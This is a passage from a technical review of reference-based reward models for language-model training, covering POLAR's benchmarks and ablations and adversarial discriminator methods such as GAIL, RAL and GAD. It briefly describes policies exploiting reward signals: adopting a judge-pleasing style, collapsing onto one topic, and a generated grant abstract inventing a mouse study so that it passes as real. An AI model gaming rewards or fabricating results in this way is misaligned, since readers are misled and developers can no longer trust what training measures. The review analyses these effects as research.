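For reinforcement learning, the team prepared 1.25 million prompts, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. One of the same four models, chosen at random for each prompt, wrote the reference. The policy being trained then answered the prompt without seeing the reference. POLAR scored the answer against the reference, and PPO used the score to update the policy. Dou and colleagues call this reinforcement fine-tuning.

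For policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each run took 32 GPUs about 48 hours, or 1,536 GPU-hours. Pre-training POLAR-7B used as much compute as about 100 such runs. Other developers can skip this pre-training because the trained model is public.

In theory, the reference represents a target policy. Here the target is a mixture of four models with different habits, and the prompt doesn't indicate which of them wrote the reference. The best strategy for the policy being trained is therefore to write answers that score well on average against all four.

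The reference also serves as an answer key. A reward model that sees only a mathematics problem and a proposed answer has to judge whether the answer is correct without help, whereas POLAR can compare it with a stronger model's answer. This helps when the reference is right, but a policy that gives the correct answer is likely to lose reward if the reference is wrong. The team built the dataset without human annotators, so its references are only as reliable as the models that wrote them.

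Later projects have used POLAR alongside other rewards. The technical report *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a scientific model trained on more than a thousand kinds of task at once. For questions with a known answer, its developers checked the result with rules and a separate verifier model. For open-ended conversation, they used POLAR-7B as the main reward, again with references from other language models. They gave POLAR only the text that came after the model's reasoning, so the model could reason at length without making its final answer look less like the reference.

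In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to review scientific papers and another to write authors' replies. They used human-written reviews and replies as references. They converted a raw POLAR score $s$ into a reward of $2\tanh(s/10)$, which lies between −2 and 2, and added separate rewards for format, use of a search tool and accurate citations. For each paper, they sampled eight outputs, subtracted the group's average reward from each reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. Comparing outputs within a group suits POLAR because scores against different references need not be on the same scale.

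### How much of the score is correctness?

The previous section gave some of POLAR-7B's scores for the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", with a one-sentence reference. InternLM's *POLAR* code repository has scores for the same question with a longer reference that also spells out the letters.

| Response | Score with short reference | Score with long reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the long reference | not given | 0.05 |
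| Short sentence, answer 3 | 0.69 (exact copy) | −6.71 |
| Short sentence in other words, answer 3 | −1.34 | not given |
| Spells out the letters, answer 3 | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Spells out the letters, says there are two, answers 3 | −9.29 | −7.11 |
| Spells out the letters, says there are three, answers 2 | −9.56 | −7.13 |
| Spells out the letters, answer 2 | −10.94 | −8.47 |
| Short sentence, answer 2 | −9.52 | −10.82 |

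With either reference, changing the correct answer, 3, to 2 while keeping the form of the response the same always lowers the score. With the short reference, the score drops by 10.2 points for the short sentence and 4.5 for the response that spells out the letters. With the long reference, it drops by 4.1 and 6.5 points, respectively.

The form of a response matters about as much. The short correct sentence scores 7.2 points more than the correct response that spells out the letters when the reference is short, but 4.7 points less when the reference is long. The comparison between the columns isn't exact, because some responses use "three" in one test and "3" in the other, but such a small change is unlikely to explain a reversal of this size.

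A correct response can lose almost all of its advantage when its form differs from the reference's. With the long reference, the short correct sentence scores only about 0.4 points higher than the two self-contradictory responses. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap corresponds to about 60% confidence that the correct sentence is better.

Some of the sensitivity to form is useful, since a developer who wants worked solutions can supply references that contain them. But POLAR also penalises a good answer whose form differs from the reference's, even if the user would have been just as happy with it.

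The model card *POLAR 7B* includes an open-ended example that asks for one short, witty sentence summarising the novel *Dune*. The reference answer is a joke about a royal teenager on a beach with no ocean, and an exact copy of it scores 0.47. A near-copy that wrongly replaces the novel's spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scores −7.71. A completely different but accurate joke, which compares the plot to *Game of Thrones* with more worms, scores slightly higher, at −6.92. Dou and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that POLAR's scores depend on more than similarity of wording.

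However, the margin is only 0.8 points, and the different joke meets every requirement of the prompt but scores 7.4 points below the copy. The inaccurate near-copy also scores about 0.9 points above an accurate summary that isn't witty. The developers chose these examples, so they show that POLAR can favour substance over wording but not how often it does.

The high scores for exact copies matter less in training than the examples may suggest, because the policy doesn't receive the reference and would hardly ever reproduce a long one by chance. But it can learn what the references have in common, such as their typical length, layout and tone. If the references tend to be long, training can encourage the policy to write long answers even where a sentence would do.

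### When the policy is better than the reference

Su and colleagues used human-written reviews as references because they assumed these were the gold standard. They then asked annotators to compare each system's reviews with the human ones.

| System | Average POLAR score | Preferred to the human review |
|---|---|---|
| InternReviewer, trained with POLAR | −0.91 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 90% |
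| Qwen3-30B, InternReviewer's starting model | −2.36 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −4.26 | 25% |

POLAR ranks the five systems in almost the same order as the annotators do, so resemblance to the human reviews was a useful guide to quality here. The exception is at the top, where GPT-5.2 had a lower POLAR score than InternReviewer but a higher win rate. This difference may be noise. All the win rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 comparisons per system, and if so, the difference between 85% and 90% is a single comparison.

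The results contradict the assumption about the references more clearly. Annotators preferred reviews written by three systems to the human ones at least 80% of the time. If the human review is worse than what the policy can already write, rewarding the policy for resembling it can make the policy worse. But InternReviewer's win rate was 5 percentage points higher than its starting model's. Its training also included rewards for format, search and citations, though, so we can't tell how much POLAR contributed.

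POLAR agreed less well with the annotators on authors' replies. It scored GPT-5.2 higher (−1.66) than the starting model (−2.16), but annotators preferred the starting model's replies to the human ones 70% of the time and GPT-5.2's only 55%. The trained model ranked first on both measures, with a POLAR score of −0.84 and a win rate of 80% against the human replies.

### Stated limits and later releases

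Dou and colleagues acknowledge that references are costly. They are moderately expensive when another language model writes them and much more expensive when experts do. Needing references also makes POLAR awkward to use for best-of-N on new prompts. A developer needs a reference before choosing among a policy's responses, and if a stronger model can write a good one, the developer could often just give it to the user.

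The POLAR paper suggests borrowing references from other prompts, so that a small collection of responses could represent the target policy on every prompt. It mentions preliminary explorations but gives no figures. A borrowed reference could still show the tone, length and layout that a developer wants, but it would not give POLAR the correct answer to the current prompt, such as that "strawberry" contains three r's. In both stages of training, the reference and the candidates always answered the same prompt, so the network would probably need further training to use borrowed references well.

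The authors also list the compute needed to sample from many policies as a limitation. If POLAR has to keep up with the policies developers want to train, the pool will need new models, and each one means more text to generate.

There has been little sign of such an update. As of April 2026, the latest news in the repository dates from September 2025, when InternLM announced that NeurIPS had accepted the paper and that POLAR had gained support for another reinforcement-learning framework. InternLM offers four models, a pre-trained and a fine-tuned version at each of the two sizes, under a licence that allows commercial use. The pre-trained *POLAR-7B-Base* is for developers who want to fine-tune on their own rankings. The team has also published results from training the newer Qwen3-8B with POLAR. The model's score on WildBench, a test of real user requests, rose from 58.4 to 72.1, while its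 score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose only from 67.5 to 68.7.

In August 2026, Su and colleagues were still using the original POLAR-7B to score text from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, although no model in its pre-training pool is newer than early 2025.

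## What POLAR's experiments show

Dou and colleagues measured POLAR's preference accuracy on ranked responses and used it to train four policies, which they evaluated on 20 benchmarks. POLAR beat larger reward models in both tests. They also trained versions of POLAR that left out parts of the method. The results suggest that most of the gain in accuracy comes from showing the reward model a reference response, and that the pre-training mainly helps the policies.

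### The preference test

The main test uses RMB, a public benchmark of 3,162 questions with ranked responses. For each question, the team took the top-ranked response as the reference and checked whether a reward model scored the second-ranked response above the third. The team also collected questions from real users and had annotators rank the responses.

POLAR was fine-tuned on exactly this task. The five reward models it was compared with were trained to score a response without a reference, so the team tested each with and without one and reported the better result. When they included a reference, they labelled it the "desired output" in the prompt and told the assistant to "provide your own unique response", which could even favour responses that differ from the reference.

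| Reward model | All pairs | STEM | Creative writing | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-7B | 76.3% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| POLAR-1.8B | 74.0% | 79.8% | 85.5% | 74.2% |
| Skywork-27B, no reference | 72.4% | 54.8% | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-27B, with reference | 70.6% | 52.4% | 60.5% | 76.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, no reference | 66.7% | 52.4% | 51.3% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2-20B, with reference | 64.5% | 60.7% | 60.5% | 64.8% |

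The paper's abstract leads with the gain on STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) questions, from 54.8% to 81.0%. Over all pairs, POLAR-7B is only 3.9 points ahead of Skywork-27B, and POLAR-1.8B only 1.6. The paper's text emphasises a 5.8-point lead over the much larger WorldPM-72B, but that implies WorldPM's accuracy was 70.5%, so Skywork-27B was the stronger competitor on this test.

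The 54.8% is also lower than the 60.7% that InternLM2-20B, a competitor, reached on STEM when it had the reference. Yet in their conference slides, *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure POLAR's lead from "the best baseline". They probably chose between the two settings by overall average, and InternLM2-20B did worse overall with references. Against the 60.7%, POLAR-7B's lead on STEM shrinks from 26 points to about 20.

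### How many pairs are behind the percentages

The paper doesn't report how many pairs each category contains, but the percentages suggest 84 for STEM and 13 for reasoning. Nearly all the STEM percentages match a whole number of pairs out of 84. For example, 46 out of 84 is 54.8%, and 68 out of 84 is 81.0%. The reasoning percentages fit 13 pairs in the same way.

If STEM has 84 pairs, POLAR-7B got 22 more of them right than Skywork-27B did. Treating the two scores as independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points either way. This is strong evidence that POLAR-7B is ahead, but its true lead could be anywhere from about 13 to 40 points.

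The reasoning results are almost uninformative because the test had only 13 pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. Both POLAR models got nine pairs right and Skywork-27B got seven. The version of POLAR-1.8B that had only been through pre-training got 12, the best score.

The overall averages fit a weighting of the twelve categories by number of pairs, not a simple mean. There are about 2,400 pairs in this weighting, and a little over half are about harmlessness, where Skywork-27B is strong. On the other thousand or so pairs, POLAR-7B would score about 75%, POLAR-1.8B 74% and Skywork-27B 68%. POLAR's advantage on ordinary requests is therefore larger than its advantage in the overall averages, though far smaller than the headline figure.

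With 2,400 pairs, the difference between two overall averages has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. POLAR-7B's lead over Skywork-27B is therefore probably real, but POLAR-1.8B's could be due to chance.

### Training policies with POLAR

For the second test, the team used PPO to train four instruction-following policies on the 1.25 million prompts described in the previous section. They repeated the training with each of the five competing reward models, again with and without references. They evaluated the trained policies on 20 benchmarks covering conversation, instruction following, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The competing reward models consistently produced better policies without references, and WorldPM-72B was the best of them for all four policies.

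| Policy | Before training | With WorldPM-72B | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR-7B beat WorldPM-72B by 2.1 to 6.7 points, and POLAR-1.8B, with a fortieth of WorldPM's parameters, also beat it each time. The abstract reports the Llama result, where the gain was largest.

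The breadth of the gains is more impressive than their average. POLAR-7B raised the score in all six groups of benchmarks for all four policies. The competing reward models often improved conversation but weakened other skills. For example, training Llama with InternLM2-20B cut its coding score from 70.7 to 58.6, whereas training with POLAR-7B raised it to 72.1.

The average is a rough measure because it mixes scales. AlignBench and MT-Bench are scored out of 10, so they hardly affect the average. WildBench scores can be negative, and Llama started at −0.89.

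Three conversation benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, account for 59% of Llama's total gain. Its AlpacaEval score alone rose from 23.7 to 72.3. The average gain was 9.0 points over all 20 benchmarks, but 4.3 over the other 17. In all three, a language model judges the answers, and the scores such judges give depend on style as well as substance. Policies trained with POLAR learn to resemble GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models, so part of the gain may come from adopting a style that the judges score highly.

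Other gains were on tests that don't depend on a judge's preferences. Llama's score rose from 29.8 to 39.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 54.3 to 70.0 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, but fell 10 points on MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning about stories. The team averaged its results over several random seeds but didn't report how much they varied, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are noise.

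### Removing the pre-training and the references

To find out where the gains come from, the team trained two simpler kinds of reward model at each size. The first was the InternLM2.5 language model trained directly on the human rankings, without POLAR's pre-training. The second was also trained without references, which makes it an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. The policy in these runs was InternLM3-8B, which averaged 56.49 before training.

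| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy's average, 1.8B | Policy's average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| References, no pre-training | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Full POLAR | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.60 | 63.18 |

References account for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, but pre-training contributes more than references to the policy's improvement. At 7 billion parameters, adding references raised accuracy by 5.7 points, while adding pre-training lowered it by 0.2 points. References added 1.0 point to the policy's average, and pre-training added 2.4.

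The abstract's headline gains are in accuracy, so pre-training contributed little to them. On STEM, the ordinary 7B model scored 54.8%, the same as Skywork-27B. Adding references raised its score to 77.4%, and adding pre-training raised it to 81.0%, a difference of only three pairs. On creative writing, the model without pre-training scored 86.8%, slightly better than POLAR-7B.

References probably help so much on STEM because they serve as answer keys. Even OpenAI's embedding model, which only measures similarity, scored 72.9% on STEM and 78.1% on creative writing, far above any competing reward model in the table. Its overall accuracy was much lower, partly because it scored only 50% on instruction following and 47% on coding, where similar texts can differ in the one detail that matters.

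The ordinary 7B model, with no references and no pre-training, raised the policy's average to 59.73. Skywork-27B, which has about four times as many parameters, raised it to 58.34. POLAR's human rankings are therefore an advantage on their own, at least for this policy. The paper gives conflicting figures for Skywork's training data, so it is unclear whether POLAR's rankings are better than Skywork's or just more numerous.

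The improvement that pre-training brings to the policy is the best evidence for the idea behind POLAR. With InternLM3-8B as the policy, pre-training accounts for most of POLAR-7B's lead over WorldPM-72B, because the 7B model with references but no pre-training scored only 0.3 points above WorldPM. But about four-fifths of the benefit comes from four benchmarks: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and FoFo, which tests following complex formats. On the other 16, pre-training added half a point on average.

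The experiment also doesn't show that learning to tell policies apart caused the improvement. Pre-training nearly doubled the amount of text the 7B network had seen, so some of the gain could come from more training or from familiarity with machine-written text. To test this, the experiment needed to include a reward model whose starting network trained on the same text by ordinary next-word prediction.

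The team also did not train a policy with the model that had only been through pre-training, so it is unknown how well a pure policy discriminator would work as a reward without human rankings. That model's accuracy of 66.3% was within a point of the embedding model's, but the table shows that accuracy can fail to reflect what pre-training adds.

### A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

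The two tests often rank reward models differently. The 7B model without pre-training was 2.5 points more accurate than POLAR-1.8B, but the policy trained with it scored 1.8 points lower. Skywork-27B was about 2 points more accurate than WorldPM-72B, but the policies trained with WorldPM scored higher in all four cases, though by only 0.2 points for Llama.

Dou and colleagues point to a third case, the comparison between POLAR's 1.8B and 7B models. They describe the two models' accuracies as similar but say the larger one is notably better for training policies. They conclude that preference tests don't measure everything a reward model can do.

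That conclusion is reasonable, but this example is the weakest of the three. The larger model was 2.3 points more accurate, a bigger gap than the one between POLAR-1.8B and Skywork-27B. Its advantage in training policies was 3.6 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, but only about 0.6 for each of the other two. More than 60% of the advantage for Llama, and about three-quarters for Qwen2.5-32B, came from the same three judged conversation benchmarks. The larger model also had more pre-training data, so its size may not explain the advantage.

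Another kind of reward model shows the same mismatch. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write out a verdict instead of giving a number. In an experiment with successive versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge, the most accurate version did not train the best policy. The length of training also mattered. A policy trained with a judge that reasoned before its verdict peaked at 803, as rated by a stronger judge, but had fallen to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained with the untuned version of the same judge was ahead, at 542. A later section discusses why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy.

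### Why not simply imitate the references?

A developer who already has a stronger model's response to every prompt could fine-tune the policy to reproduce those responses instead of training it with POLAR. In a test on three of the policies, this fine-tuning hardly changed the average score for InternLM3-8B (56.49 to 56.44) or Qwen2.5-7B (54.95 to 54.66), and raised it from 64.49 to 65.82 for Qwen2.5-32B. Training with POLAR-7B on the same prompts and references gave averages of 63.18, 60.90 and 70.47, respectively.

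Imitation failed unevenly across benchmarks. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's AlpacaEval score from 37.3 to 75.5, close to POLAR's 78.9, so copying the references is enough for most of the largest single gain. But it cut the same model's score on KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, from 57.4 to 45.1, and Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score fell from 24.3 to 2.8. The policies seem to have picked up the stronger models' style while losing some of their own skills.

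In theory, reinforcement learning doesn't have to beat direct fitting. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2026, points out that a reward model can't contain more information about preferences than the data it was trained on, and that sampling from the policy adds none. It also proves that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions.

In outline, the proof starts from the fact that any policy $\pi$ can serve as a reward model, with its log-probability $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the score. It assumes that the allowed reward models are exactly those that policies can represent in this way. Fitting a reward to the preference labels then gives $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that a direct fit would find. The best policy for a reward $r$ has probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$ when a bonus for varied output replaces the KL penalty. Since $e^{\log\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$,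 reinforcement learning recovers $\hat\pi$. A similar theorem covers the version with a KL penalty, where the direct method is DPO.

In the paper's experiments, however, two small language models learned to summarise posts better when they trained on their own summaries. One version of each model trained directly on pairs of summaries labelled with human preferences, using DPO. The other used the same pairs to train a reward model, wrote 25 new summaries for each prompt, and applied the same DPO loss to the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o compared each version's summaries with human-written ones. The 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of these comparisons after direct training and 56.1% after training on its own summaries. At 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%.

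The paper favours the explanation that judging is often easier than writing. Learning a simple rule for recognising a good summary takes fewer examples than learning to write one. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple rule, whereas direct fitting has to search the much larger set of all possible policies with the same data.

This fits POLAR fairly well. Checking a candidate against a reference is easier than writing the reference. A policy rewarded for agreeing with the reference can also reach the same result in its own way, whereas imitation requires it to reproduce the exact words of four different models.

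The theory doesn't fully account for POLAR's result, though, because the imitating policies had only the references, while the policies trained with POLAR also benefited indirectly from the human rankings and the pre-training corpus. The 7B reward model without pre-training gives a fairer idea of what reinforcement learning adds. InternLM3-8B scored 60.76 when trained with it, so about 4.3 of the 6.7 points between imitation and full POLAR don't require policy discrimination.

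### Does it matter who wrote the references?

Another possible cause is the strength of the models that wrote the references. All four were far more capable than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies. When POLAR rewards agreement with their answers, it passes on some of their knowledge, which an ordinary reward model can't do if it never sees those answers. The failure of imitation shows that strong references aren't sufficient, but they may still be necessary, since the team never varied which models wrote them.

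Research on other reference-based methods suggests that good references are valuable even with very simple rewards. *BLEUBERI* (2025) trained policies with BLEU, an old machine translation measure that counts the short word sequences two texts share. On four instruction-following benchmarks, policies trained this way with high-quality references were competitive with policies trained with conventional reward models, for all three starting models. Human evaluators also rated the outputs of the two kinds of policy about equally good.

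*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave references to language models acting as judges. References from frontier models made weaker judges substantially more accurate, and high-quality references, such as those written by people, also improved stronger judges. The researchers then had models improve themselves using their own reference-guided judgements. This worked better than imitating the references or judging without them, the same ordering that POLAR's experiments found. The method involved no policy discrimination, and its gains matched those from ArmoRM, a strong reward model fine-tuned on preferences.

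These results suggest that the reference probably accounts for much of POLAR's success in training policies, although in the ablation it accounted for only 1.0 point for the 7B model. Both can be true, because a reward model benefits from a reference only if it uses it well, and pre-training may teach POLAR to do this. An experiment could test this explanation by pairing each reward model with references of different quality.

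### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated POLAR's main experiments. The preference test should be easy to rerun because InternLM's models and scoring code are public. A new comparison of policies would take far more work, because it needs a reference for every training prompt and a full reinforcement-learning run for each reward model.

The existing applications don't fill the gap. *Intern-S1* combined POLAR with many other rewards, so the model's strong results can't be credited to any one of them. Su and colleagues, whose reviewing model the previous section described, plotted each reward separately. The rewards for correct format and tool use levelled off within the first 100 training steps, while the POLAR reward kept rising slowly until the end of training. A policy can evidently keep learning from POLAR for a long time. But the reward also rises during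 over-optimisation, so the curve alone can't show that the reviews kept getting better.

POLAR's experiments lack a useful control, a training run with a random reward. Such a reward carries no information about quality, so any improvement under it must come from the training procedure. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), which develops another reference-based reward for open-ended writing, includes this control. It compares its reward with a random number between 0 and 1, BLEU, a newer Skywork model and other rewards.

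Researchers have also developed newer reward models than those POLAR beat. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) class POLAR as a "foundation" reward model and object that its pre-training doesn't teach it to reason about why one response is better. In their results on another benchmark, RM-Bench, Skywork-27B scored 94.3% on safety but only 59.2% on mathematics, which supports POLAR's finding that its performance was uneven between harmlessness and STEM. But Nemotron-Super, a 49-billion-parameter reward model, scored 91.4% on the same mathematics questions. On subjects like these, a reference helps a reward model less if the model can work out the answer itself.

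## Discriminators trained together with the policy

Dou and colleagues train POLAR once and then freeze it, so a policy can exploit any flaw in its scores throughout training. Other methods train the discriminator and the policy together. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's latest output from expert examples, and the policy is rewarded for output that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

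### The adversarial loop

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this arrangement in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They took the generator and discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues had used for images and applied them to reinforcement learning. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy produces samples.
2. The discriminator trains on these and on the expert's samples, and learns to give each one a probability $D$ of being the expert's.
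3. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce samples with a high $D$.

GAIL compares how often the expert and the policy take each action in each situation (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*). For text, that would mean scoring each token given the tokens before it. The language-model methods in this section take the simpler approach of scoring the whole response once.

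Suppose an expert gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, and the policy starts by giving each 50% of the time. The ideal $D$ for a response is again $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the expert's probability of giving that response and $q$ is the policy's.

| Policy's share of A | $D$ for A | $D$ for B | Response with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | A |
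| 100% | 0.44 | 1.00 | B |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

If the discriminator stopped training after the first row, a policy without a KL penalty would end up always giving A, which exaggerates the expert's preference for A. Retraining corrects this because once the policy never gives B, any B must come from the expert, so the reward shifts towards B. The two responses get equal reward only when the policy matches the expert. The loop can still fail, since a policy that switched entirely to the higher-reward response in every round would alternate between A and B forever.

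A single frozen POLAR model serves many policies, while co-training requires running and updating a second model throughout each policy's training. But co-training needs no human rankings and no pre-training on other policies.

### When the discriminator wins too early, or can no longer win

Early in training, a discriminator may confidently reject everything the policy writes, a problem Goodfellow and colleagues noticed with images. Most of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and usually divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation, as Su and colleagues did with POLAR's rewards. Rewards of 0.001 and 0.002 can therefore change the policy as much as rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, even if the small difference is noise. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies this conversion of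 scores into policy updates as the main difficulty once a trained critic replaces a live teacher.

Warming up the policy and the discriminator before the main training helps. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models to resemble a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. For the warm-up, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's responses and trained the discriminator at the same time. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score on a chat test from 50.8 to 49.7, which the team attributes to the discriminator separating the two models too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score to 49.0, about the same as the 49.2 from imitation alone.

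If the policy comes to match the expert, $D$ is 0.5 for every response and the signal disappears. In theory this is right, since there is nothing left to learn, but a real discriminator keeps giving verdicts. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports that a critic judging one answer at a time can only guess near this point, and that training became unstable. The critic sampled each verdict from its own probabilities, and the policy received a reward of 1 or 0, so two equally good answers could get opposite rewards. Using the probability itself as the reward removes this source of noise.

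The formula that converts the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward also affects which responses the reward can distinguish. GAIL's original reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, rises from 0.69 to 4.61 as $D$ goes from 0.5 to 0.99, but it hardly distinguishes between poor responses. The alternative, $\ln D$, separates poor responses widely and good ones very little. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) argues for using $D$ itself, which can't exceed 1, so a few extreme scores can't dominate an update. With an ideal discriminator, the average of this reward is highest, at 0.5, when the policy's distribution equals the expert's.

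### How Reinforced Adversarial Learning works

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL) applies the loop to language models that reason before they answer. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (October 2026), Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues investigated whether a collection of good answers could replace the rule-based checker that usually supplies the reward for these models.

The generator writes 8 or 16 responses per prompt, each with reasoning and a final answer. The judge, a separate language model, reads the prompt and one answer and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The generator's reward is the probability that the judge assigns to A. The team trains the judge as an ordinary classifier and the generator with GRPO, plus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

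The judge doesn't receive the generator's reasoning, because the reference answers come without any and its presence would reveal which answers were generated. Hiding the reasoning also leaves the generator free to reason in any way that leads to convincing answers. Answers in the wrong format get zero reward and stay out of the judge's training data, so that stray reasoning doesn't end up there.

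An update gate keeps the judge from getting too far ahead of the generator. It tracks a moving average of the judge's accuracy and skips the judge's updates while that average is above a threshold (90% for multiplication, 75% for the other tasks). The gate can skip at most 20 or 50 updates in a row, depending on the task, so the judge still learns from recent answers.

The last and largest experiment added two methods to stabilise training. First, a third of each batch for the judge came from a replay buffer of answers from the generator's previous 500 batches. Second, the rewards were computed by a second copy of the judge, whose weights were a running average of the judge's weights. Each update moved this copy 0.5% of the way towards the latest judge, so it needed about 140 updates to absorb half of a change.

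### Tasks with a checkable answer

For three tasks, the team had a checker but hid it from RAL and used it only to measure the results. The generator's first task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The second, Countdown-Code, was to combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and write it into a program that came with an editable test. The third was to work out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation that represents the molecule's structure as a line of text.

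| Task (generator size) | Checker as reward | Checker × judge | Imitation | RAL, smallest judge | RAL, largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (0.6B) | 93.8 | 92.5 | 0.5 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code (1.7B) | 85.8 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) |
| SMILES to formula (8B) | 67.9 | 77.6 | 94.5 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for Countdown-Code, where they are average rewards that include some credit for well-formed wrong answers.

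A larger judge helped in all three tasks. On Countdown-Code, generators trained with the smaller judges levelled off or got worse. The generator trained with the 14B judge came close to the one trained with the checker, and the generator trained with the 32B judge passed it after 4,000 steps. That lead is only 2 points, and each figure has a margin of error of more than 2 points. The lead on multiplication is even smaller. RAL also trained for longer than the runs it was compared with, because it had to learn its reward first. It is therefore safer to say that RAL matched the checker on these two tasks.

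On the chemistry task, the judge's lead over the checker is too large to be chance. But the checker gave only 1 or 0, so the generator learned nothing from a prompt when all eight of its answers were wrong, while the judge could still score one wrong formula above another. A checker that gave partial credit would have been a fairer comparison. Imitating the reference answers beat every reinforcement-learning run by a wide margin, so a developer who had them would do better to fine-tune on them directly.

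The paper's title slightly overstates how little the judge is given. In the multiplication task, the judge's prompt describes A as an "exact-product reference", and in Countdown-Code it lists the rules that a valid solution must follow. A large model that can already check arithmetic can use these hints from the start, which may explain part of the benefit of size. The chemistry prompt has no such hint, and the gain there from an 8B to a 32B judge was 4.3 points, just outside the margin of error.

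### Abstracts that pass as real

The other two tasks have no checker. In one, an 8B generator had to write a plausible abstract for a research paper. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the prompt didn't mention this. The generator shifted almost entirely to biomedical subjects as it trained with a 14B judge. The variety of its abstracts fell at first, then recovered.

For comparison, the team used a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown a real abstract next to each generated one and told that the real ones were biomedical. The generator's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Co-training probably prevents this sort of collapse, because a judge trained on examples where only the generated abstracts mention oysters soon learns to give those abstracts lower scores. However, Haiku had also never been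 trained on the reference abstracts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

The final task was to write an abstract for a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only its title. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to pick the generated one. The table gives the share of wrong picks, which would be 50% with random guessing. The human evaluators all had, or were working towards, a PhD in a biomedical field.

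| Author of the abstract | Five language models as evaluators | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| RAL's generator before training | 4% or less | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| Imitation of the reference abstracts | 4% | not tested |

People couldn't tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. But they also mistook the untrained generator's abstracts for real ones more often than those of any frontier model. RAL's human score has a margin of error of 9 points, and if the untrained generator's is similar, the 11-point difference between them could be chance. The increase from 4% or less to 35% with language models as evaluators is stronger evidence that training worked.

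A generated abstract can also pass as real without being sound. One states that preliminary studies in mice showed a nanomedicine outperforming the most advanced drug of its kind. The generator was given only a title, so the result is invented. Real abstracts often cite preliminary findings, so a judge that rewards resemblance to them will reward the claim whether or not anyone did the experiment. Bou and colleagues suggest giving the generator and the judge real results as a natural next step.

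### Learning from a teacher's text

Chi and colleagues developed generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a student model using only text from a stronger teacher model, not its probabilities. They collected responses from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, to about 200,000 prompts. The discriminator started as a copy of the student, modified to output a single number. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's response above the student's.

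Training with GAD raised GPT-4o's rating of the 14-billion-parameter student from 50.0 to 52.1 on prompts like those in training. Training by imitation raised it to 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7. Human annotators also preferred the GAD student's responses to the imitation-trained student's in most comparisons.

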